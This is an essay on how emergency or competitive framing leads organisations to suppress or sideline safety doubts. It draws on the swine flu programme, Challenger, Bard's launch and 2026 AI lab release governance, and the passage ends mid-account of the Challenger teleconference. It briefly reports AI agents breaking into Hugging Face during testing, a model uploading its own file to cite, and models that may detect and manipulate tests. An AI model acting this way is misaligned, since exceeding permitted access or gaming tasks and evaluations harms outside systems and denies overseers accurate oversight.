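# Pressure to suppress or quietly escalate safety doubts in emergency deployments

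## What an emergency deployment is and how a safety doubt travels

Organisations sometimes put a technology into use faster than their own rules normally allow, because the people in charge believe that waiting would lead to deaths or let a rival win. Some of the scientists and engineers who built it may doubt that it is safe. Investigators of major accidents have repeatedly found that people inside the organisation had such doubts beforehand, and that the doubts did not change the decision. The problem has a long history in spaceflight, wartime weapons research and emergency vaccination. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face it too, because they compete to release new models and also employ people to look for dangers in them.

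An emergency deployment puts a technology into use on a shortened timetable because someone claims that waiting would cause serious harm or loss. Suppose a school's boiler fails during a January frost, and the head teacher hires gas heaters and has them running in the classrooms by the next morning, without the usual inspection. That is an emergency deployment even if the frost is about to end, because the claim doesn't have to be true. The caretaker thinks the heaters may give off carbon monoxide in rooms with sealed windows. He hasn't measured anything, but he knows this type of heater and has looked at the vents. He has a safety doubt, which is a reasoned but unproven concern that a system may cause harm if people use it as planned.

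Voice means telling someone able to act about a concern. The caretaker exercises it if he tells the head teacher, who can switch the heaters off. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern, as when a teacher who gets a headache every afternoon suspects the heaters but says nothing because the head looks exhausted. A teacher who never made the connection is unaware rather than silent. Suppression is any act or arrangement that stops people from stating a doubt, recording it or passing it on. The deputy head suppresses the caretaker's doubt by telling him to leave the heaters out of the maintenance log. A reporting form with no space for unlisted problems can unintentionally have the same effect. Quiet escalation means taking a doubt to more senior people in private, without telling colleagues, regulators or the public. The caretaker does this if he telephones the chair of governors at home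 and no teacher, parent or inspector hears about it. The call may well work quickly, but he and the teacher with the headaches will not find out that the other also has evidence about the heaters.

### The five steps

A doubt changes a decision only if someone notices a problem, judges it worth raising and states it, and a person with authority then understands it and acts on it. If a doubt passes each of these five steps with probability p₁ to p₅, given that it passed the previous ones, its chance of passing all five is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If every probability were 0.8, an invented figure, about one doubt in three would get through. Making a single step perfect, for example with a reporting line that every employee trusts, would raise the chance only from 0.33 to 0.41.

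People miss a fault when nobody looks in the right place or when the test is too weak to show it. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledges on the web page that tracks its safety policy that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the risk of seriously underestimating the models' abilities to be low. The policy itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

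Someone who notices a problem may still decide that it does not merit other people's time. The evidence is usually ambiguous, earlier alarms may have come to nothing, and it is easy to assume that a better-placed colleague has already checked. Written criteria can leave room for judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. An employee who disagreed might have had to rely on a different reading of the same results, without a failed test to cite.

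Silence and suppression are the obvious failures at the third step. A person can also understate a doubt when raising it, presenting a reason to stop as a question for the next meeting.

An executive can hear a doubt without understanding it. A specialist who says that she "cannot exclude" a failure may mean it as a warning, and her listener may take it as reassurance. The listener also needs the authority to delay the deployment, which a sympathetic colleague may not have. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Researchers report such cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. So after a researcher decides that a case deserves attention, people with more demands on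 their time judge it again.

The last step fails when the person who understands the doubt lacks the power to delay, acts too late, or sets the doubt aside for bad reasons, as managers did when they launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 over engineers' objections. The step can succeed even if the deployment goes ahead. If the head teacher understands the caretaker's worry and keeps the heaters on, but borrows a carbon monoxide alarm and opens some windows, the doubt has changed the decision.

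### How an AI laboratory decides on a release

An AI model begins with a training run, in which it learns from large quantities of data and then from practice on tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides what follows into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. Reviewing it only before public release would come too late for some dangers. For example, during internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,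 published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that works by practice and reward.

The reviews are based on a written safety framework, in which a company lists the dangers it tracks and sets thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to Californian and European rules. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in full in April 2025, has thresholds called High and Critical. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. OpenAI's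 *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the 2025 revision. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, has the authority to delay a release while safety concerns remain. The November 2026 account mentions both bodies and places the committee on the board of the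 OpenAI Foundation. Its wording is looser, since it states that determinations "may be" reviewed with the group and overseen by the committee, and an outsider cannot tell how often that happens.

These arrangements keep changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Financial Times also reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

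Anthropic follows a similar order but uses different documents. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, internal experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with any deployment that depends on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers already create. Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each model, but Anthropic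 promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

The thresholds leave a good deal to judgement. Models cross Anthropic's line for automated AI research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power (more hardware combined with better methods) by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. Staff would then have to judge whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and competent people could disagree.

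At both companies, the person who must understand a doubt and act on it is usually a senior executive who also answers for commercial results. Outsiders have recently joined the earlier steps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside its laboratories. These organisations may well notice problems that employees miss, but their announced task is to assess and report.

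### Two possible errors

A decision-maker risks either releasing a harmful system or delaying one that people need. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, H the harm if it is, q the chance that extra time would reveal and fix the fault, and D the harm from delay, which occurs whether or not the doubt is right. On average, delay is worth it when p × q × H is greater than D. Suppose the chance of danger is one in fifty, the harm would be 1,000 deaths, and another month of testing has an even chance of revealing and fixing the fault. The month then saves ten lives on average, which justifies a delay that causes two deaths but not one that causes a hundred. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and the people harmed by a delay are often not those a faulty system would hurt. Even so, a doubt can be entirely reasonable without justifying a delay.

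Some emergencies are real, such as an epidemic in which people fall ill and die while a regulator waits for more data. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) describes health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo using Claude during an outbreak of a rare, deadly Ebola strain. Staff at the World Health Organization's office for Africa used to spend up to a day on each report about the outbreak, and with Claude they finish one in less than an hour. This is a company's account of its own product, and helping to write reports is a fairly safe use of AI, but the outbreak was urgent regardless of the company's interest in describing it.

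AI developers more often point to their rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version makes no unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen and that it remains free to pause. The argument deserves close examination because Anthropic makes money by releasing models, though that does not make the argument false.

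In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the size of the risk depends on choices, including whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. But he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and thinks companies can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) speaks for a group of forecasters who would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. The two sides disagree largely about how much time safety requires. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country could not be enough, and they read Amodei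 as expecting that it could.

Shorter delays do happen. Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also writes that no safety incident prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It is not clear from these announcements whether an employee's doubt led to any of the delays.

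### Choosing cases by how they ended

Most evidence about ignored safety doubts comes from disasters, after which investigators find and publish the memorandum that predicted the failure. Nobody holds an inquiry into a launch that went well, so a doubt that proved wrong tends to stay unpublished, if anyone wrote it down at all.

The distortion can be large. Suppose staff raise serious doubts before 200 of 1,000 urgent releases. Ten releases end in disaster, eight of them after a doubt. An investigator who studies the ten disasters finds a disregarded warning in eight and concludes that managers do not listen. But a manager who receives a doubt is dealing with one of the 200 releases, and only 4 per cent of those end in disaster. Where nobody raised a doubt, the rate is two in 800, or 0.25 per cent. Disaster is therefore 16 times as likely after a doubt, which makes doubts well worth hearing,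 even though 96 per cent of the releases that prompt them go well. The investigator could not work out either of those figures from the ten disasters alone.

The record also contains few successful doubts. When an organisation holds a release, repairs the fault and proceeds, there is no accident to investigate, and the delay may even look like a false alarm. This scarcity makes organisations seem less responsive to doubts than they are, while having too few mistaken doubts on record makes doubters seem more reliable than they are.

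Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it did at the time. In October 2025 an OpenAI model that was supposed to cite publicly available data could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. To a reader who knows about the break-in, the upload looks like an early sign of models exceeding their limits, but a sensible engineer in 2025 could have classed it as cheating on a test. Judging that engineer fairly would require knowing what else had gone wrong that month and how many similar oddities had led to nothing serious.

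Litigation produces the same kind of evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the lawyers who listed the incidents already knew about the break-in. If the case brings out messages that employees wrote before July 2026, those would be better evidence of what people at the company doubted at the time.

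## How calling a situation an emergency changes the test a doubt must pass

A doubt that would delay a release in an ordinary month may not delay one in an emergency, even with the same evidence. Emergency framing means presenting a decision as urgent enough to suspend the usual tests, timetable or rules, whether or not it is that urgent. This framing changes how much evidence a doubter has to show and how quickly.

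At the school with the broken boiler, the head teacher begins by saying that the classrooms are too cold to teach in. The school must confirm its order for gas heaters by four o'clock, or the hire company will give them to another customer. The head describes what closing would mean for pupils with exams next week and for parents who can't miss work. By early afternoon the staff are choosing between heaters and closure, and nobody mentions moving two classes into the hall, which has electric heating. When the caretaker says he is worried about the vents, the head asks whether he can prove there is a problem by four. He can't, because the gas engineer is busy until Thursday, so the head sets the worry aside.

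Nobody has shown that the heaters are safe or that the caretaker is wrong. His doubt failed the test because it could not be settled before the deadline. But the deadline applied only to hiring the heaters, which the school had to do by four o'clock. It could have left them switched off until the engineer came.

### How long a hold is worth

The earlier rule for weighing a delay assumed that extra time would either fix the fault or achieve nothing. A delay may also prevent only part of the harm, so r, the share of the harm it would prevent, replaces q. The delay is then worthwhile when p × r × H exceeds D, where p is still the chance of danger, H is the harm the delay is meant to prevent, and D is the harm caused by waiting.

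Suppose p is 0.02, r is 0.5 and H is 10,000. The hold then averts an expected harm of 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 100. If each day of waiting causes a harm of 30, the rule allows a hold of three days (90) but not four (120). This assumes three days are enough to avert half the harm. If the necessary test takes a week, waiting causes a harm of 210 and the hold fails the rule, even though the doubt is as well founded as before.

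Now suppose a manager says that any delay will lose the whole programme, at a cost of 1,000. The hold would then cost ten times what it saves. A hold is worthwhile only if the probability that the doubt is true exceeds D ÷ (r × H). That threshold is 90 ÷ 5,000, or 1.8 per cent, for the three-day hold, and 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20 per cent, if the programme is at stake. The doubt has to be about 11 times as likely to be true, although the system is no safer and the evidence is no weaker.

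However, the loss of the programme is rarely certain. If a three-day hold has a probability c of losing the programme, its expected loss is 90 + 1,000c, so the hold is still worthwhile when c is below 1 per cent. A manager who treats the programme's loss as certain is claiming that c is 1, and can reasonably be asked for evidence, just as the doubter can.

A hold also helps only if what people learn could change the decision. If the leadership will release the system whatever a test shows, and will not use the time to prepare for the harm, then r is zero and even a one-day hold is wasted. Anyone who asks for time should be able to say which result would lead to which action.

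### What hurry and threat do to attention

People in a hurry may never weigh the downsides of their options. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, arranged for 40 theology students walking between two buildings to pass a shabbily dressed man slumped by the side of the road. Some of the students were on their way to give a talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan. The experimenters told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. According to Stanford SPARQ, a university centre that summarises behavioural research, 63 per cent of the unhurried students stopped to help, compared with 45 per cent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 per cent of those in the greatest hurry. The subject of the talk made no significant difference.

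The experiment split students across three levels of hurry and two kinds of talk, with about seven in each combination, so the percentages are rough and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the parable. It is also not established that the hurry effect would replicate at anything like its original size. Wills and Van Bavel's teaching video about the experiment demonstrates the method but is not an independent test.

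Stanford SPARQ suggests that people with time to spare notice more of their surroundings, and that people in a hurry have to choose between helping and their other goals. A hurried engineer might likewise miss an odd test result, or see it and decide that the colleagues waiting for her report matter more. But checking odd results is part of her job, whereas the students had no particular duty to the stranger, so the experiment can't show how far a professional duty would offset the hurry.

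Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a threat to vital interests affects people, groups and organisations in similar ways. They take in less information, control passes to fewer people higher up, and they fall back on the response they know best. That response may work well in a familiar crisis but badly in a new one. On this account, a safety doubt has further to travel to reach someone who can act, and gets less attention when it does. Staw and his colleagues based their argument on earlier studies and collected no new data.

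Later work only partly supports the theory of threat rigidity. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found the predicted effects for threats but not for opportunities. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research, concluded that scholars had often strayed from the theory's assumptions, and called for clearer evidence on which threats produce rigidity and in what circumstances. Threat rigidity is therefore a plausible reason for a release team to hear fewer doubts under pressure, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular team will. Training may help. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) proposes borrowing from crew resource management, which teaches aircraft crews to share information and question one another's decisions.

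### The 1976 swine flu programme

In early 1976 laboratories identified an influenza virus resembling that of the 1918 pandemic in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Blood tests indicated that it had spread among more than 200 recruits, one of whom died, but investigators found no sign of it in the surrounding communities. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), had to advise the government before the next flu season. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, draws on interviews with most of the main participants and records what people privately believed as well as what they said in meetings.

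Sencer consulted a committee of outside experts on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, as Neustadt and Fineberg report in their chapter *Sencer Decides*. None gave a figure at the meeting, because they regarded their estimates as personal judgements, not scientific facts. They did agree that a pandemic was possible, that people under 50 had no natural protection, and that for once there was time to make enough vaccine for everybody.

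Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's public health school, was the chief advocate of pausing for more evidence. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. A New York Times reporter who attended remembered him asking at what point in the preparations and the course of the disease they would switch from preparing to immunise everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. Nobody answered. Alexander spoke so mildly that other members only vaguely recalled a remark about stockpiling, and Sencer, who was chairing, did not ask him to elaborate.

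Sencer had a serious objection to stockpiling the vaccine. Vaccination takes about two weeks to give protection, but an infected person falls ill within days. His staff feared that air travellers would carry the virus across the country before clinics could use the vaccine, a danger they called "jet-spread". A senior health official also warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

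On 13 March Sencer finished a memorandum for David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, described the situation as "go or no go" and asked for an immediate decision. The manufacturers did face a real deadline. They grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that farmers would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, which would have stopped production for several months. But vaccination could not begin until the vaccine had been made, so the decision to vaccinate the population did not have to meet the same deadline.

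Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the memorandum went up through the government. Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic and was told it was "unknown". In *Cooper Endorses*, another of Neustadt and Fineberg's chapters, he explains that he took this to mean more than zero, and thought no government could tell voters afterwards that it had done nothing because the risk was only 2 or 5 per cent. The same day he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", although most of the experts had thought a pandemic unlikely five days earlier.

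Mathews had also treated a pandemic as if it were bound to be as deadly as the one in 1918. Sencer's memorandum put American deaths in that pandemic at 450,000. If a new pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of occurring and was certain to be as deadly, the average toll would be 9,000. If it also had only a 2 per cent chance of being that deadly once it occurred, the average would be 180, leaving aside deaths in a milder outbreak. With both chances at 20 per cent, it would be 18,000. The experts could all favour vaccination while holding very different views of the danger, and the meeting gave them no reason to find out whether they disagreed.

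At the White House, James Cavanaugh, a presidential aide, asked whether the government could order the vaccine first and decide later how to distribute it. Someone at the health department told him that the spread of the virus by jet travel ruled this out, and he dropped the matter. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make President Gerald Ford decide twice. Another participant thought they could not reject Sencer's memorandum, because someone would leak it.

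Ford did ask for other opinions. On 24 March he met a group of scientists. Alexander was not among them, because Cavanaugh did not know him and nobody else had proposed him. Everyone raised a hand in favour of proceeding. When Ford asked for objections, there was a long silence. He offered to hear doubts in private and waited briefly in the Oval Office, but apparently nobody came, and he then announced the programme. Neustadt and Fineberg found that many of the scientists had assumed the decision was already made. One later regretted not telling Ford that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

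The proposal to wait came up again before anyone outside the trials had received an injection. In *Field Trials*, Neustadt and Fineberg quote a letter in which Alexander urged Sencer to make the vaccine but hesitate to use it unless there was another outbreak. In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had supported the programme in March, argued for a stockpile with trained volunteers who could immunise a whole area in a day or two. Sencer replied that the virus would move too fast. His staff had assumed that many emergency workers would need recruiting and training after an outbreak began, and had not examined Sabin's option of training them beforehand.

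Mass vaccination began in October, about six months after Ford's announcement. Clinics vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and the pandemic never came. But doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* counts 1,098 cases nationwide between October and the end of January, 532 of them in people recently vaccinated against swine flu. It estimates the added risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which for 45 million people comes to fewer than 450 cases. As with a faulty polio vaccine in 1955, the harm became visible only after many people had received injections.

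This outcome does not by itself prove Alexander right. He had not predicted Guillain-Barré syndrome, and there would probably have been no pandemic whether the odds of one were 2 per cent or 20. Sencer, who ran the agency, and Millar, who ran the programme, still argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They write that the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the small risk if the virus had spread. But they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate, and that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

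Their defence of making the vaccine is stronger than their defence of injecting it without a second outbreak. In their *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg say they would have separated the two decisions and tied vaccination to a public trigger, such as another outbreak of a given size. They turn Alexander's question into a general one: what evidence, about which things and by when, would make us change course, and to what? In this case, the answer depended heavily on how quickly people could be vaccinated. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have vaccinated their populations within six weeks or two months of an outbreak, while the CDC expected most programmes to take two to three months. The experts could have investigated that disagreement in March, while the manufacturers were buying eggs.

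### Competition as the emergency

In a commercial race, a competitor's launch can serve as the emergency. Weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. According to employees, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the product ethics reviewers that they might have to compromise. Products would still need to score 100 per cent on child safety, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, where reviewers might otherwise have insisted on 99.

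One Google employee called Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, worse than useless in an internal message group and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. A tester reported that Bard's advice on how to land a plane would regularly have led to a crash. In March 2023 members of Gennai's team judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled them. Gennai disputes that the decision was hers alone. She says she added to the team's list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

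If Gennai's account is right, the doubt reached people with authority and may have affected the terms of the launch. Some employees considered the checks sufficient and thought Bard safer than competing chatbots, and a former product manager welcomed the urgency after years of caution. Staff who worked on ethics said speaking up had become futile. Both groups could be describing the same process fairly. But the reason for the lower fairness score was to release products faster, and Bloomberg reported no new evidence that bias did less harm than Google had thought.

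OpenAI declared its own code red three years later, after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees on 1 December 2025 that this was a critical time for ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on the product and postponed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

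Accounts differ on whether the emergency hastened that release. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it existed before Altman's memo. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, which is different from doubting its safety. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

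This is much weaker evidence of a lowered safety standard than the Google case. Simo described a code red as a way to concentrate resources on one priority, and a company can do that without relaxing any tests. Employees who hear the phrase would benefit from asking whether any release criteria have changed.

### If a rival will go first

By 2026, the competitor in these arguments was often a country. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development because the Chinese would not. If China pulled ahead, he said, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

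The best case for the argument is that a hold by one developer may prevent little harm and sacrifice a great deal. In the earlier example, where the doubt made a hold worth 100, suppose a rival will soon release a similar system that would cause four-fifths of the same harm anyway. The hold now averts a tenth of the harm instead of half, so its value falls to 20, which is less than the loss from holding for a single day. The careful developer may also lose the customers and researchers that give it influence over safety standards, or a hostile government may gain a military advantage. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it gave up its unconditional commitment to pause. People can accept this argument and still take the dangers very seriously, since the more powerful the technology is, the more it matters who controls it.

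But the claim that a rival would cause most of the harm anyway needs evidence for the particular danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had delayed those tests until its safeguards were ready, a Chinese laboratory's progress would not have caused that break-in. The argument is stronger for a dangerous ability that any advanced model will soon have than for a fault in one company's system.

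The length of the hold matters too. A developer with a two-month lead might lose it by stopping for a year, but not by stopping for three days. Bessent's wording doesn't allow for this distinction. If nothing else matters, the harm from falling behind is unlimited, and no chance of disaster could justify a day's delay, even for a system its makers couldn't control. Such a system would be of little use in a contest with China.

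Each side can also justify continuing by pointing to the other's refusal to pause. If neither trusts the other, it may be unwise for either to stop alone for long, but both have a reason to seek a joint limit that each can verify. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over the race, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

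Companies don't always act in line with their calls for common limits. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. A company may have sound objections to a particular bill, but opposing rules that would also bind its competitors weakens its claim that competition leaves it no choice.

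## How schedules and past commitments shift the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines whether those who say a system is safe or those who say it is unsafe must prove their case. On an ordinary day, the head teacher would have asked the hire company for an inspection certificate and kept the gas heaters off until it came. When the head instead asked the caretaker to prove by four o'clock that the heaters were dangerous, the burden had already moved from the hire company to the caretaker.

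A deadline can shift the burden of proof in an afternoon, and earlier decisions can shift it over weeks. Suppose the school has run the heaters since Monday. The head has paid for a month's hire and told parents that the problem is over, so returning the heaters would mean admitting an expensive mistake. Hiring more of them instead would be escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a choice that is going badly because one is already committed to it. The flames have also burned yellow all week instead of blue, a sign that the gas isn't burning completely. The caretaker reported this on Monday, but nobody fell ill, and by Friday the staff think yellow is just how these heaters burn. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed them.

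A new head who had no part in hiring the heaters would find it easier to send them back, but might well believe staff who say that the flames are always yellow. A visiting inspector would notice the flames at once, but that would not get the heaters turned off if the school's rule was to keep them on until someone measures carbon monoxide. A fresh decision-maker therefore helps against escalation, and comparing the equipment with its original specification helps against normalisation, but neither determines who bears the burden of proof.

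### Putting more money into a failing choice

Barry Staw, who later proposed threat rigidity with two other researchers, tested escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, then read figures showing that the chosen division had either done well or declined over the next five years. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first.

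On average, students gave a division that had declined about $13.1 million of the new money if they had chosen it themselves and about $9.4 million if they had inherited it. When the division had prospered, the average was below $10 million in both cases.

Having made the first choice themselves led students to give the struggling division $13 million, nearly $4 million more than students who inherited the failure gave. Both groups read the same figures, and both could reasonably think that a struggling division needs research money more than a healthy one does. Bowen (1987), in *The Escalation Phenomenon Reconsidered*, objected that the feedback in experiments like this is often ambiguous, so persisting may be a reasonable response to a dilemma. The money was also imaginary. Still, the basic finding has held up reasonably well. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues,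 2012), a meta-analysis of several decades of research, confirmed that people responsible for the original decision tend to commit more to it, though responsibility was one influence among several.

An executive who has promised a release date is in a similar position to the student who chose the failing division. The theory predicts that a colleague who had no part in the promise would be more willing to give up the date after reading the same test results. The executive might still act on a doubt, but the theory predicts that it would have to be stronger.

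### How damaged seals became acceptable

The space shuttle's two booster rockets burned solid fuel inside steel segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep the hot gas in. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one.

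They concluded from tests and calculations that a ring could lose about three times as much rubber as any had lost so far and still seal. Flights continued, and erosion returned in 1984. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, engineers found soot where gas had blown past the main rings in two joints. That April, gas burned through a main ring in one of the nozzle joints and eroded the backup. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, but he waived it before each later flight, including Challenger's last.

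Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, wrote to his management in July 1985 that the company risked losing a flight unless it gave the problem top priority. Thiokol set up a team to work on a redesign, but the shuttle kept flying in the meantime, and team members complained that they could not get the people and materials they needed.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its 1986 report, he attacked the idea that the rings had a safety factor of three. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion was evidence that the engineers didn't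 understand the joint.

A run of successful flights was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been one in 25 on every flight, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk as low as one in 100,000 while working engineers put it closer to one in 100, and 24 successful flights were too few to show which estimate was more accurate.

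### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch several times when forecasters predicted that the temperature at Cape Canaveral would fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers calculated that the O-rings would be slightly below freezing at launch. At 8.45 that evening, engineers and managers in Utah, at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center joined a teleconference. The Rogers Commission later reconstructed the call from sworn testimony and the charts Thiokol had faxed.

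Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the January 1985 flight. Boisjoly described the soot from that flight, which had the worst leakage past the seals in any field joint (a joint between segments). His colleague Arnold Thompson had laboratory results that suggested why cold mattered. In flight, the joint opened within a second of ignition. When a test rig released a squeezed ring, the rubber took 2.4 seconds to touch the metal again at 75°F, and at 50°F it still had not done so after ten minutes.

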